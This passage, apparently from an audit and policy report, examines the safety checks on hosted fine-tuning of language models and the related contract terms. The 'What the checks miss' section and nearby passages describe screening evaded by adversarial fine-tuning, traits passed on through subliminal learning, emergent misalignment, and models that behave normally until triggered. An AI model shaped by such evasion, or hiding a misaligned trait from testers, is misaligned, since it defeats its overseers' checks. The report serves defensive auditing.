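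A pass is also hard to interpret without the number of test questions. In an invented example, a host asks 100 questions in each category and blocks any model that gives more than five harmful answers. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 4 per cent should pass but will fail 21 per cent of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 7 per cent should fail but will pass 29 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 50, these error rates fall to about 5 per cent and under 1 per cent.

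The more categories a host tests, the more likely it is to fail a model that should pass. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent in every category would nearly always pass any one of the 100-question tests, but across 13 independent categories it would fail at least one about 18 per cent of the time. A host can reduce this problem by using new questions to repeat any test the model narrowly failed or narrowly passed. Retesting only the failures would let more unsafe models through.

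A host should test each checkpoint before the customer can deploy it, because an early checkpoint may behave differently from the last. Microsoft says that a customer who pauses a job on its platform receives a deployable checkpoint only after the safety evaluations. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI gives each saved checkpoint its own safety test.

Customers of both companies can also tune a model they have already tuned. If a host compared each new version only with the one before, it could miss a slow decline. Five jobs that each cut the refusal rate by 3 percentage points would take it from 98 to 83 per cent without any single job looking alarming. The host should therefore use a fixed pass mark, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, or compare every version with the original base model.

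Passing the host's test does not show that a model is ready for the customer's purpose. The bank's chatbot could pass in every category and still give the wrong rule about overdrafts. Microsoft lets customers deploy a model automatically after training succeeds, but the bank should leave this option off until it has run its own tests. Those tests should use the same system message (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) as the training did. Microsoft advises customers to keep that message unchanged to preserve quality. Testing with the same message also matters for safety, because some misaligned models behave normally until a question resembles their training data.

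### Filtering, monitoring and switching off

A runtime filter can still block a dangerous answer after tuning has weakened the model's refusals. Microsoft applies its filters to both base and tuned models. By default, they cover the same four harm categories, copyrighted material, and user prompts meant to override the model's instructions. When content triggers a filter, the software returns an error naming the category.

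Customers can adjust Microsoft's runtime filters, but not the severity levels in its fine-tuning checks. In June 2026, Microsoft described all of the filters' safety policies as configurable. Two banks could therefore run identical tuned models with quite different protection. An auditor investigating a harmful answer needs the filter settings in force that day, because the defaults may not have applied.

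According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information in a model's responses, and customers set the filter thresholds for other harms. Whether all of these filters apply to tuned Gemini models is unconfirmed.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers for GPT-5 and later models. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access to GPT-5. Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform cannot assume that this process covers them, because the last models they can tune there belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI says only that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

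Abuse monitoring looks for patterns over time that a filter reading one request may miss. Microsoft's software looks for recurring signs of misuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, usually by another AI model and sometimes by authorised employees. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. Customers that may want to avoid human review, such as a hospital with confidential records, can turn it off with Microsoft's approval, along with the storage that supports it, although automated checks may continue. An auditor can verify this in the Azure portal, where "ContentLogging" will be set to "false". Turning off storage protects patients' confidentiality, but it also means that investigators will later have no samples from Microsoft to examine.

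Google also runs classifiers on the prompts and answers it logs for abuse monitoring, and its employees may assess flagged prompts and contact the customer. The logs stay in the customer's chosen region, but according to Google Cloud, the customer's own encryption key does not protect them, even if the customer encrypts its tuned Gemini model with that key.

Google and Microsoft can suspend a customer's access for recurring or severe abuse, which may shut down services unrelated to the tuned model. If a retailer's chatbot starts giving dangerous answers because of a training mistake, withdrawing that one model would be more proportionate. With its newer models, OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole company if the customer attaches an anonymous identifier to each user. OpenAI warns that it cannot currently unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake.

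The table gives the latest date for which each company's practice is documented. Amazon's checks on models tuned through Bedrock are unconfirmed.

| Check | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training file | Rejects some files as unsafe, according to customers; rules unconfirmed | Four harm categories; the job fails above a fixed severity (2025) | Reports dropped examples with reasons; safety screening unconfirmed |
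| Tuned model | 13 categories, each with a fixed pass mark (June 2026) | Simulated conversations in four categories (2025); safety evaluations still in use (May 2026) | Optional quality evaluation; safety test unconfirmed (July 2026) |
| Failed test | Blocks deployment and names the categories | Blocks deployment, names the categories and waives the charge | Unconfirmed |
| Runtime filter | Classifiers described for GPT-5 and later; cover for tuned GPT-4.1 unconfirmed (June 2026) | Covers tuned models; customers can adjust it (June 2026) | Fixed and adjustable filters; cover for tuned models unconfirmed (July 2026) |
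| Abuse monitoring | Can warn a customer and block individual users of newer models (June 2026) | Automated review and some human review; approved customers can limit it (May 2026) | Automated review of logs; staff may assess flagged prompts (August 2026) |
| Loss of access | One end user or the whole organisation | Limits on, or suspension of, the account or subscription | Suspension or termination of access |

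### Why most flags can be wrong

Malicious jobs are probably rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent customers. Take an illustrative host with 100,000 jobs, 100 of them malicious. Its check catches 90 per cent of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 90 bad jobs and 999 good ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3 per cent.

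If the host automatically blocked every flagged job, it would reject about 11 legitimate jobs for each malicious one, and ten malicious jobs would still get through.

Flags are much more useful for deciding which jobs people should review. At two hours each, reviewing the 1,089 flagged jobs would take one person about 1.3 years of work.

A more thorough option is an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates a fine-tuning job and assesses its risk. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* studies this approach. It is unconfirmed how well these agents perform on real customers' jobs, so the second row of the table below is based on the assumption that a check catches half of the malicious jobs. All figures are illustrative.

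| Bad jobs among 100,000 | Bad jobs caught | False-alarm rate | Bad jobs flagged | Good jobs flagged | Correct flags | Bad jobs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% | 50 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% | 500 |

Reducing false alarms from 1 to 0.1 per cent of good jobs raises the share of correct flags far more than any improvement in the catch rate could. If a check caught every malicious job but also flagged 1 per cent of good jobs, only 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

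The last row shows why a check that is bad at finding attackers can still be good at finding accidents. If 5,000 of the 100,000 jobs had unintentionally weakened a model's refusals, most flags would be correct. A host could reasonably hold the flagged models back automatically and offer the customers help with retraining.

Combining two checks involves a trade-off between missing malicious jobs and flagging good ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious, and a file check and a model test each catch 90 per cent of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the good ones, with independent errors. If the host acts when either check flags a job, it catches 99 malicious jobs but also flags about 1,990 good ones. If it acts only when both do, it flags about ten good jobs but misses 19 malicious ones. In practice the errors will overlap, since a file that looks harmless may also produce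 a model that looks harmless, so the second check will help less than this calculation suggests.

The number of false alarms a host should accept depends on how dangerous the model could be. Delaying 999 honest customers for two days may be reasonable if a malicious version could help someone build a biological weapon. The same delay would be hard to justify for a small model that adds little to what attackers can already do with free software.

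### What the checks miss

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* reports that data screening can be evaded, so a host should treat a file that passes screening as only one piece of evidence.

Data can also change a model's behaviour in ways that no reader of the file would expect, even when the customer means no harm. In experiments on what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another model on the lists, its preference for owls increased too, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect was largely limited to pairs of models built from the same base model. The numbers seem to carry traces of how the first model's weights differ from the base model's, and a model with the same starting weights can pick up those traces.

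Customers who fine-tune hosted models often train them on text written by other models. OpenAI's guide recommends using a large model's answers to train a smaller one, for example GPT-4.1's answers for GPT-4.1 mini. The concern is greater when a customer uses its own tuned GPT-4.1 to generate training data for a fresh copy of GPT-4.1. If the tuned model has picked up a bad trait, the new one might inherit it even after the customer has removed every objectionable answer. Stricter screening of the text would not help much, but a record of which model wrote it would let the host or customer test that model as well.

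Tests have a similar weakness because they measure only what their designers thought to include. None of Microsoft's four categories covers dishonesty, fraud or insecure code, so a file of programming answers with hidden security flaws could pass the screen and still cause emergent misalignment. OpenAI's categories are broader and include instructions for illegal acts, but they could still miss a model that misleads a customer about a loan without advising anyone to break the law.

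A misalignment test would narrow this gap. It should include questions in the customer's own format as well as general ones, for the reason given earlier about system messages. The host could also examine the model's internal features, which in OpenAI's research showed signs of a problem before the ordinary misalignment test did. No host is confirmed to do this for customers' models.

Runtime filters miss the same errors as the tests if they use the same categories. For example, if the bank's chatbot tells a customer that a suspicious transfer is safe, the answer contains nothing that a filter for hate, sex, violence or self-harm is designed to block. Only the bank can catch such errors, by testing the chatbot on real banking questions and having staff read a sample of its answers.

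### Honest customers refused by mistake

Customers have complained about false alarms on both OpenAI's and Microsoft's platforms. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer tuning GPT-4o mini reports cutting a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. The deleted lines included some that merely mentioned politics. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, Cohen (2024) reports that Microsoft rejected a GPT-4o training file for violence although OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged it.

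The results can also change over time. One customer trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses, a task not obviously connected to any harm category, and the tuned model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then repeated an older job that had passed, with the same data, settings and random seed, and it failed too. Someone replied in the thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem and that new jobs should work. This suggests a fault or a change on OpenAI's side rather than in the data. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that a carefully prepared dataset could be blocked a month later.

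These are the customers' own accounts, and not all of the customers showed their data. People whose jobs went smoothly also have little reason to post. The complaints show that customers found some decisions impossible to understand, but they don't measure the false-alarm rate.

Screening is especially likely to reject data from customers in medicine and security, because their legitimate data resembles harmful data. A crisis line might train a model to help its counsellors respond to people who are thinking about suicide, and nearly every example would mention self-harm. A security company's file might explain how malware works so that the model can recognise it. If these customers remove the difficult examples to pass the screen, their models will perform worst on the most important cases.

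Microsoft's sample message tells customers to fix the data and try again. OpenAI's guide suggests adding training examples in the categories that failed. Neither document describes an appeal to a person. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science research, but whether it covers fine-tuning is unconfirmed.

A better process would let such customers explain their purpose before uploading. The host could then have a specialist read a sample of the file, and record its reasons for any exception. The host should limit the exception to that purpose and still test the tuned model, because accurate medical data can weaken refusals too. Vetting customers and screening their data support each other, since a mention of suicide means something different in a crisis line's file than in one from an anonymous account.

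### Training methods that preserve safety

A host or customer can also reduce the damage during training. The simplest method is to add examples of harmful requests answered with refusals, so that the model is still trained to refuse while it learns the new task. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, this prevented only part of the damage.

The method costs little. Google charges by the number of tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of passes. If the bank added 1,000 refusals of 200 tokens each and the host made three passes, the bank would pay for 600,000 extra tokens. The chats already account for 90 million, so the bill would rise by less than 1 per cent.

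The larger problem is that the model may start refusing reasonable questions. A bank that adds many refusals about money laundering to its training data may end up with a chatbot that won't explain why a transfer is under review. The bank could pair each refusal with a similar but harmless question and a helpful answer, so the model learns the difference. It should also test the model on questions that were not in the training data, or it will find out only whether the model memorised the refusals.

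Customers can also protect the model by improving their data. On Microsoft's platform, they can give a single answer in a conversation a weight of 0, so the model reads it as context but does not learn to imitate it. The bank could do this with a wrong answer that a colleague corrected later in the same chat. Whether Microsoft's screen ignores answers with a weight of 0 is unconfirmed.

#### Limiting changes to the opening words

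A host can also train the model normally on most of an answer while holding its first few words close to what the base model would have written. This makes sense if refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. A simple version adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ log p(t) + λ × [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(5)]

Here p(t) is the probability that the model assigns to token t of the customer's answer. D(t) measures how far the model's probabilities for that token have moved from the base model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. From the sixth token onwards, the penalty does not restrict what the model learns.

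In the earlier invented example, tuning raised the relative score for "Sure" by 3 and cut the refusal rate from 98 to 71 per cent. If the penalty held the rise to 0.5, the model would still refuse about 97 per cent of the time. This assumes the penalty has the same effect on harmful requests as on the customer's examples, which may not be true, since the customer's file probably contains no harmful requests.

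To calculate the penalty, the host must also run each example through the base model. By the earlier estimate, this adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, or a third more computing for one pass. If the host saves the results and reuses them over three passes, the increase is about a ninth.

The penalty would prevent some customers from getting the change they are paying for. The retailer's complaint sorter answers with a label such as "late_delivery", which may be no more than five tokens long. Keeping those tokens close to the base model's usual answer would stop the model from learning to sort complaints. The method suits longer answers, such as the bank's. Its effect on the closed models that customers can now tune is unconfirmed.

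#### Steering internal features

The remaining method works on the model's internal activity. Researchers can represent a trait, such as the "toxic persona" that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, as a direction v in the numbers h that the model computes while it processes text. During training, the host replaces h with

h + a × v

where a sets the strength of the push. This sounds backwards, because it pushes the model towards the bad trait. But training changes weights only as far as necessary to make the desired answers more probable. If some of the customer's answers are easier to produce with the bad trait, the added push already supplies it, and the weights have less reason to change in that direction. The host then removes the push before anyone uses the model.

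A host could instead suppress the direction during training, so that the model has to learn the task without it. OpenAI's experiments on the toxic persona suggest that the direction matters, but they do not show that suppressing it during training would protect a customer's model.

The addition takes almost no computing. Most of the work is in finding the right direction for each base model and checking that steering does not damage useful abilities. For example, a company that trains staff to recognise fraud may need a model that can imitate a convincing fraudster, and steering against deception could make it worse at that. Only a company with access to the weights can use this method or the penalty on opening words. Customers can add refusals themselves, but they have to ask the host about the other two methods. It is unconfirmed which hosts use either of them.

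### A checklist for auditors

An auditor should start by asking how the host measured its error rates. The host can run trial jobs on its own platform, some with known faults and others with clean data from difficult fields such as medicine and security. It needs a fair number of each, because if it catches 27 of 30 faulty jobs, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent. To be reasonably confident that false alarms are below 1 per cent, it would need to run about 300 clean jobs with none flagged.

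The auditor can then judge the results against the model's capabilities. If the model is weak and only identified business customers can fine-tune it, it may need little more than an automatic test and a working filter. For a highly capable model, or for reinforcement fine-tuning with the customer's own grader, the auditor should expect convincing evidence for every item below. A developer that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice should also be able to explain how these controls fit its commitments under the code.

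| Question | Evidence to request | Reason to judge the control inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the host screen everything that shapes the training? | A description of the screen; results for files and graders | It checks prompts but ignores answers or graders |
| Does anyone know where the data came from? | The customer's record of sources, including any model that wrote the data | Nobody can identify the model behind generated data |
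| Does the host test every version that the customer can use? | A dated result for each checkpoint and each repeated tuning | A checkpoint can go into service untested |
| Do the tests cover more than refusals? | Test categories; misalignment questions in general and product-specific formats | The tests use only a few content categories |
| Is a pass meaningful? | Number of questions, pass marks, scores and the base model's scores | Only a verdict survives |
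| How often is the host wrong? | Results of trials with faulty and clean jobs | The host gives a catch rate but no false-alarm rate |
| Can an honest customer challenge a refusal? | Number of appeals, time to a decision and share overturned | The customer can only delete data and try again |
| Which filters protect the people who use the model? | The settings in force on a given date and who approved them | The host can show only its defaults |
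| Will anyone notice misuse after release? | Monitoring settings; a sample of past alerts and responses | Storage is off and nobody else keeps records |
| Can the host withdraw one tuned model quickly? | The time taken in a recent drill | It has never tried, or can only suspend the whole account |
| Do the controls stay up to date? | A log of changes to models, screens and pass marks, with repeat tests | The host changed a check without measuring its error rates again |

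## Writing the contract between developer and customer

A customer can see the host's test scores, filter settings and incident records only if the host agrees to share them, so an auditor's access to much of the necessary evidence depends on the contract. Under their standard terms, OpenAI and Microsoft do not give other customers access to a customer's data or tuned model. OpenAI's terms also leave the customer with most of the risk from the customer's own training data and product, and they contain no clause on who owns the tuned model.

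Section numbers below refer to the version of OpenAI's business contract that took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI replaced that version on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes some clauses from the new version. Those clauses match the old ones, but customers should check the rest against the current text. OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027 and will keep existing tuned models running only until it retires their base models, so its terms now matter mainly for deletion, reuse of answers and claims over past use. They also show what to look for in other contracts. This report has not confirmed what Google, Amazon and Mistral promise about tuned models in their contracts.

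### Ownership and exclusive use

Under section 4.1, the customer keeps its input and owns its output, but a tuned model fits neither category well. A customer could argue that the new weights are output because the service produced them from the customer's file. But the section concerns output that the customer receives, and the customer never receives the weights. Section 9.1 also gives the customer no ownership rights in OpenAI's services. The better reading is that OpenAI owns the tuned model. Maginative's undated article *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reports the same.

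Exclusive use matters more than ownership from day to day, because an adapter is useless without its base model. OpenAI (2026) promises that custom models "are yours alone to use", and Microsoft (2024) made a similar promise about models tuned on its platform. However, section 3.1 bars customers from reselling access to their accounts. A customer may build the model into its own product, but should get written permission before selling other developers direct access to the model.

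Ownership matters when the contract ends. Under section 11.3, OpenAI deletes "all Customer Content" within 30 days, which the agreement defines as input and output. If the tuned model is neither, OpenAI has no clear duty to delete it. A bank that moved to another host could leave behind a model trained on 50,000 of its support chats. The contract should therefore require the host to delete the tuned weights and every checkpoint.

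### Use of the training file

OpenAI promises in section 4.2 not to use customer content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Microsoft promises not to train foundation models on customers' data without their permission or instruction. It also says that model providers such as OpenAI do not use the data to improve their own models.

It is less clear whether a training file counts as input. The agreement defines input broadly enough to include one, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, refer to "the Input or fine-tuning files", which suggests that they are different things. If they are, the promise in section 4.2 does not clearly protect the file. OpenAI's privacy commitments probably protect it, since ConductAtlas summarises them as ruling out the use of tuned models to train other models. The version of the agreement for US government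 buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, is clearer because it allows training on customer content only for fine-tuning and similar work "solely for the benefit and use of Customer". Other customers could ask for the same wording.

In section 4.3, the customer warrants that it has all the rights and permissions needed to provide its input. The warranty has no exception for honest mistakes. If 0.1 per cent of the bank's chats contained a pasted newspaper article, 50 chats might breach it. A customer could ask to limit the warranty to problems that a reasonable check would have found.

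### Prohibited uses and suspension

Section 3.3 forbids customers from bypassing safety measures, which would cover training a model to stop refusing requests. It also forbids using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Customers may, however, use output to tune models on OpenAI's platform or to build classifiers that they do not sell or distribute.

The ban on competing models affects honest customers who have to leave OpenAI's platform. The retailer could use its tuned model's labels to train a complaint sorter elsewhere, because the sorter is a classifier for its own use. The bank would take more risk by tuning a Gemini model on its old chatbot's answers. It could argue that a bank's support chatbot does not compete with OpenAI, but OpenAI could reply that the answers were improving a rival's model. The bank can avoid this dispute by training on the original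 chats between its staff and customers.

OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaches the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or to prevent a "security emergency", which includes any credible risk of harm. It promises to keep emergency suspensions narrow but doesn't promise this for the other two grounds, so a customer could lose access to all its tuned models because one employee broke a policy. The government version of the agreement removes breach as a ground and limits a suspension to as long as reasonably necessary. A smaller customer could ask the host to switch off only the offending model when that would solve the problem.

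### Notice before the base model retires

OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and promises three months for specialised variants, but it can withdraw previews with about two weeks' notice. These periods are in its documentation, not in the agreement. In section 12.1, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to the documentation in all material respects, so a customer could argue that short notice, or the lack of a safety test that the documentation describes, breaches this warranty. A customer that depends on six months' notice would be safer with a separate promise.

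If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to choose to terminate (section 2.3). Unless the customer terminates for cause, any unpaid part of its minimum commitment becomes due immediately. A company that has paid $250,000 of a $600,000 annual commitment when its tuned model shuts down may therefore owe the other $350,000 if it leaves. The agreement does not make clear whether leaving under section 2.3 counts as termination for cause. Government buyers get a proportional refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for.

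### Copyright indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, here the cost of a copyright claim. OpenAI gives separate indemnities for its services and for their output.

The indemnity for services covers claims that OpenAI's technology infringes someone's rights. It excludes claims arising from customer content or from modification by anyone other than OpenAI. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, excluded "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by others, as well as training data from the customer. OpenAI runs the fine-tuning job on a hosted platform, so a customer can argue that OpenAI made the modification. OpenAI could reply that the customer ordered it and chose the data. The same disagreement arises over who modifies a model under the EU AI Act, and a contract can settle it for the indemnity.

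Fine-tuning does not by itself remove OpenAI's indemnity for output, but under the service terms the indemnity does not apply if the customer lacked the right to use its input or tuning files to produce the disputed output. Suppose a publisher tunes a model on 10,000 articles, 40 of them unlicensed, and the model then reproduces a passage from a novel that was not in the file. The better reading is that the exclusion applies only if the unlicensed articles contributed to the passage, since it concerns the right to use the file to generate that particular output. On a stricter reading, the exclusion might apply simply because the publisher lacked rights to part of the file.

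The publisher can look for evidence by giving the same prompt to the untuned base model. If the base model also reproduces the passage, the publisher's file was probably not the cause. The publisher should run this test as soon as a claim arrives and save the result, because the test is impossible once the base model is retired.

OpenAI also excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, which could affect many ordinary business tools. A customer also loses cover if it ignored or disabled OpenAI's filters, or if it should have known the output was likely to infringe. Beta services are not covered, so the customer should check whether the tuning method is in beta.

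Microsoft has promised to defend customers of its Azure OpenAI service against copyright claims over output and to pay any adverse judgments. To qualify, a customer must have implemented every safeguard that the documentation requires, according to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Berry (2025), an analyst who follows Microsoft's licensing, expects few customers to meet the conditions. A customer that plans to loosen a filter should first check whether it will lose this protection, and should keep dated records of its settings.

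In 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told TechCrunch that the commitment covered Microsoft's training data but not a customer's, according to a repost by AIPressRoom. A tuned model's output could therefore be covered against claims about the original training but not claims about the customer's file. The comparison with the base model would also help show which kind of claim it is.

| Point | OpenAI | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models |
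|---|---|---|
| Owner of the tuned model | No clause; probably OpenAI | Unconfirmed |
| Use by other customers | Promised not to happen (January 2026) | Promised not to happen (March 2024) |
| Training general models on customer data | Only with explicit agreement (May 2025) | Only with permission or instruction |
| Copyright claims over output | Indemnity with no cap (November 2026) | Defence and payment of judgments; any cap unconfirmed |
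| Infringing file from the customer | No cover for output the customer had no right to generate from it | No cover for the customer's training data (2023) |
| Required safeguards | Must use the relevant features OpenAI provides | Must implement every mitigation in the documentation |
| Previews | No cover for beta services | Covers paid previews (2023) |

### Losses from bad answers

Neither copyright promise covers bad advice from a tuned model. Section 14.2 of OpenAI's agreement limits each party's total liability, with a few exceptions, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the bank pays OpenAI $3,000 a month, and its chatbot wrongly approves ten suspicious transfers of $20,000 each. If the bank's customers recover the $200,000 from it, the bank could normally get no more than $36,000 from OpenAI, even if it proved a breach of contract.

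The result may be worse for the bank if its customers sue OpenAI instead. Under section 13.2, the bank, as OpenAI's customer, must indemnify OpenAI for claims related to the bank's applications or content, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. The bank might then have to pay the whole $200,000 and OpenAI's legal costs. The government version removes this indemnity, though probably because US law restricts open-ended promises by federal agencies. A private customer could ask for a narrower change, such as an exception for losses caused by the host's failure to run the safety tests it describes.

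### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a training file contains information about identifiable people. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer is normally the controller and the host is the processor. OpenAI (2025) adopts this division in its data processing addendum, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the addendum, OpenAI must follow the customer's instructions, which include the settings the customer chooses. The customer warrants that it has given people the necessary notices and has any consents it needs. A bank, for example, must therefore have a legal basis for training a chatbot on messages that people sent for another reason, such as to report a lost card.

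The addendum describes a service to which customers do not intend to send sensitive data, although some may arrive unexpectedly. A crisis line that deliberately trains a model on messages about suicide does not fit that description and should have it changed before uploading anything. In the US, OpenAI requires a separate healthcare addendum for protected health information and warns that not all its services are designed to handle such information.

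#### When the host screens the file

The host's role is less clear when it screens the file for harmful content. OpenAI's agreement lets the company use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and the addendum treats the agreement as part of the customer's instructions. On that reading, the customer has instructed OpenAI to do the screening, and OpenAI remains a processor.

But the customer cannot turn the screening off or choose what it detects, and the screening mainly protects OpenAI and the public. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing, regardless of its label in the contract. An automatic check that only accepts or rejects a file fits the processor role fairly well. Keeping abusive content after the contract ends and sharing information about it, as section 11.3 allows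 in some cases, looks more like a controller's work. The host would then need its own legal basis and would have to inform the people concerned and answer their requests. The customer should ask how long the host keeps flagged examples and mention the screening in its own privacy notice.

#### Deletion after training

Suppose one of the bank's customers asks it to delete her chats after it has used them to train the chatbot. If the request reaches OpenAI, the company may redirect it to the bank but will not answer it without the bank's permission. The bank can remove the chats from its own records and delete the training file, which OpenAI otherwise keeps indefinitely, according to ConductAtlas. But the host cannot simply remove the effect of her chats from the adapter, because all the training examples changed the same weights.

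The GDPR does not specify whether those weights are themselves personal data. Under recital 26, this depends on whether anyone could identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use. The bank could test this by prompting the model with the beginnings of her chats and checking whether it completes her name, address or other details. If the bank removed such details before training and the test finds nothing, it has a good argument for keeping the model. If the model reveals her address, the bank should take it out of use and retrain without her chats.

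Retraining an adapter costs much less than retraining a base model. The bank's job uses about $108 of computing, by the earlier estimate. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond to a request, so the bank could retrain monthly. That would cost about $1,300 a year in computing, plus the host's other charges and the cost of repeating the bank's tests. The bank must also delete old checkpoints and any copies in other regions.

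This solution works only while the host still accepts fine-tuning jobs. Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, customers may be unable to tune GPT-4.1 from April 2027 but keep their tuned versions until October. During those six months, a customer that could not justify keeping its tuned version would have to delete it without a replacement.

### What a contract can and cannot do about statutory duties

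OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not assign roles under the EU AI Act or require either company to pass on the documents the Act requires. Section 16.8 makes OpenAI and the customer independent contractors, not agents. This supports the view that a customer does not modify the model on OpenAI's behalf, but it does not determine who the provider is.

A contract cannot transfer a duty that the law places on one of the companies. If the host agrees to display the notice telling visitors they are talking to AI but forgets, a regulator can still fine the bank. The bank could try to recover the fine from the host, but the liability cap in the earlier example was $36,000, and a fine under the Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or more. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce promises to repay fines. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a company that has paid full compensation for a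 data protection breach can recover from any other responsible company the share that company owes.

A contract is more useful for obtaining information. The customer can require the developer's model documentation, the scores behind a safety verdict, notice before the host changes a filter, and evidence after an incident. The host can require the customer to provide a record of the data's sources and promptly report dangerous answers.

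The confidentiality terms in section 10 bar both companies from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. California requires the bank to publish a description of its training data. If the bank wants that description to link to OpenAI's documentation for the base model, it should get permission in advance, because the law does not clearly require the link.

### When a cloud company is in the middle

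A customer that fine-tunes an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Foundry platform has a contract with Microsoft, so the customer cannot rely on OpenAI's notice periods or indemnities. It also normally cannot enforce an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

The terms can differ from model to model on the same platform. For some models from other publishers, Microsoft may give the publisher the customer's contact details and usage volume. According to an older version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, the publisher's responsibility for the model and its output depends on the model's licence. The customer therefore has to read that licence as well as Microsoft's terms.

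Anthropic's Claude models differ in that Anthropic runs them and controls how long it keeps data, while Microsoft provides the platform and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum. Another answer there says that no single document fully describes data retention. It is unconfirmed whether customers can tune Claude through Foundry. Before uploading a file to any cloud platform, customers should find out which company will store it.

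The contract with the cloud company should require it to pass the developer's documents and incident warnings to the customer, and the customer's reports to the developer. If the bank takes two days to report a critical incident and the cloud company takes two more to forward the report, a developer with a 72-hour deadline could inform the state a week after the incident.

Microsoft does not share customers' data with OpenAI, so OpenAI may be unable to investigate a dangerous answer. The customer could agree in advance to release the relevant prompts and training examples, with personal details removed, after a serious incident.

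### Points to settle before uploading data

With OpenAI, negotiated changes belong in a signed order form, which takes priority over the other documents under section 16.2. The form also protects the customer from most later changes to the agreement. It should state that it overrides the service terms, because they have their own priority clause.

| Settle this | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
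| Rights to every source in the file | A newspaper sues over a copied article, and the publisher has no indemnity because it never licensed the article |
| Whether data protection and deletion terms cover the file, tuned weights and checkpoints | A company changes hosts, and its former host keeps a working checkpoint |
| Legal basis, sensitive data and deletion requests | A hospital has to withdraw its chatbot because it never established that it could train on patients' messages |
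| Access to test scores, filter settings and logs | A user reports a dangerous answer, and the customer can show only that the model once passed a test |
| Limits on suspension | One employee's experiment takes a retailer's customer service offline |
| Notice, refunds and time to retrain | A tax adviser loses its tuned model in the middle of the filing season |
| Payment for bad answers | A bank compensates its customers and then receives the developer's legal bill |
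| Reuse of the model's answers | A company trains a replacement on them, and its old host demands that it stop using the new model |
| Incident contacts at every company involved | A warning waits in the cloud company's support queue all weekend while the model keeps answering |
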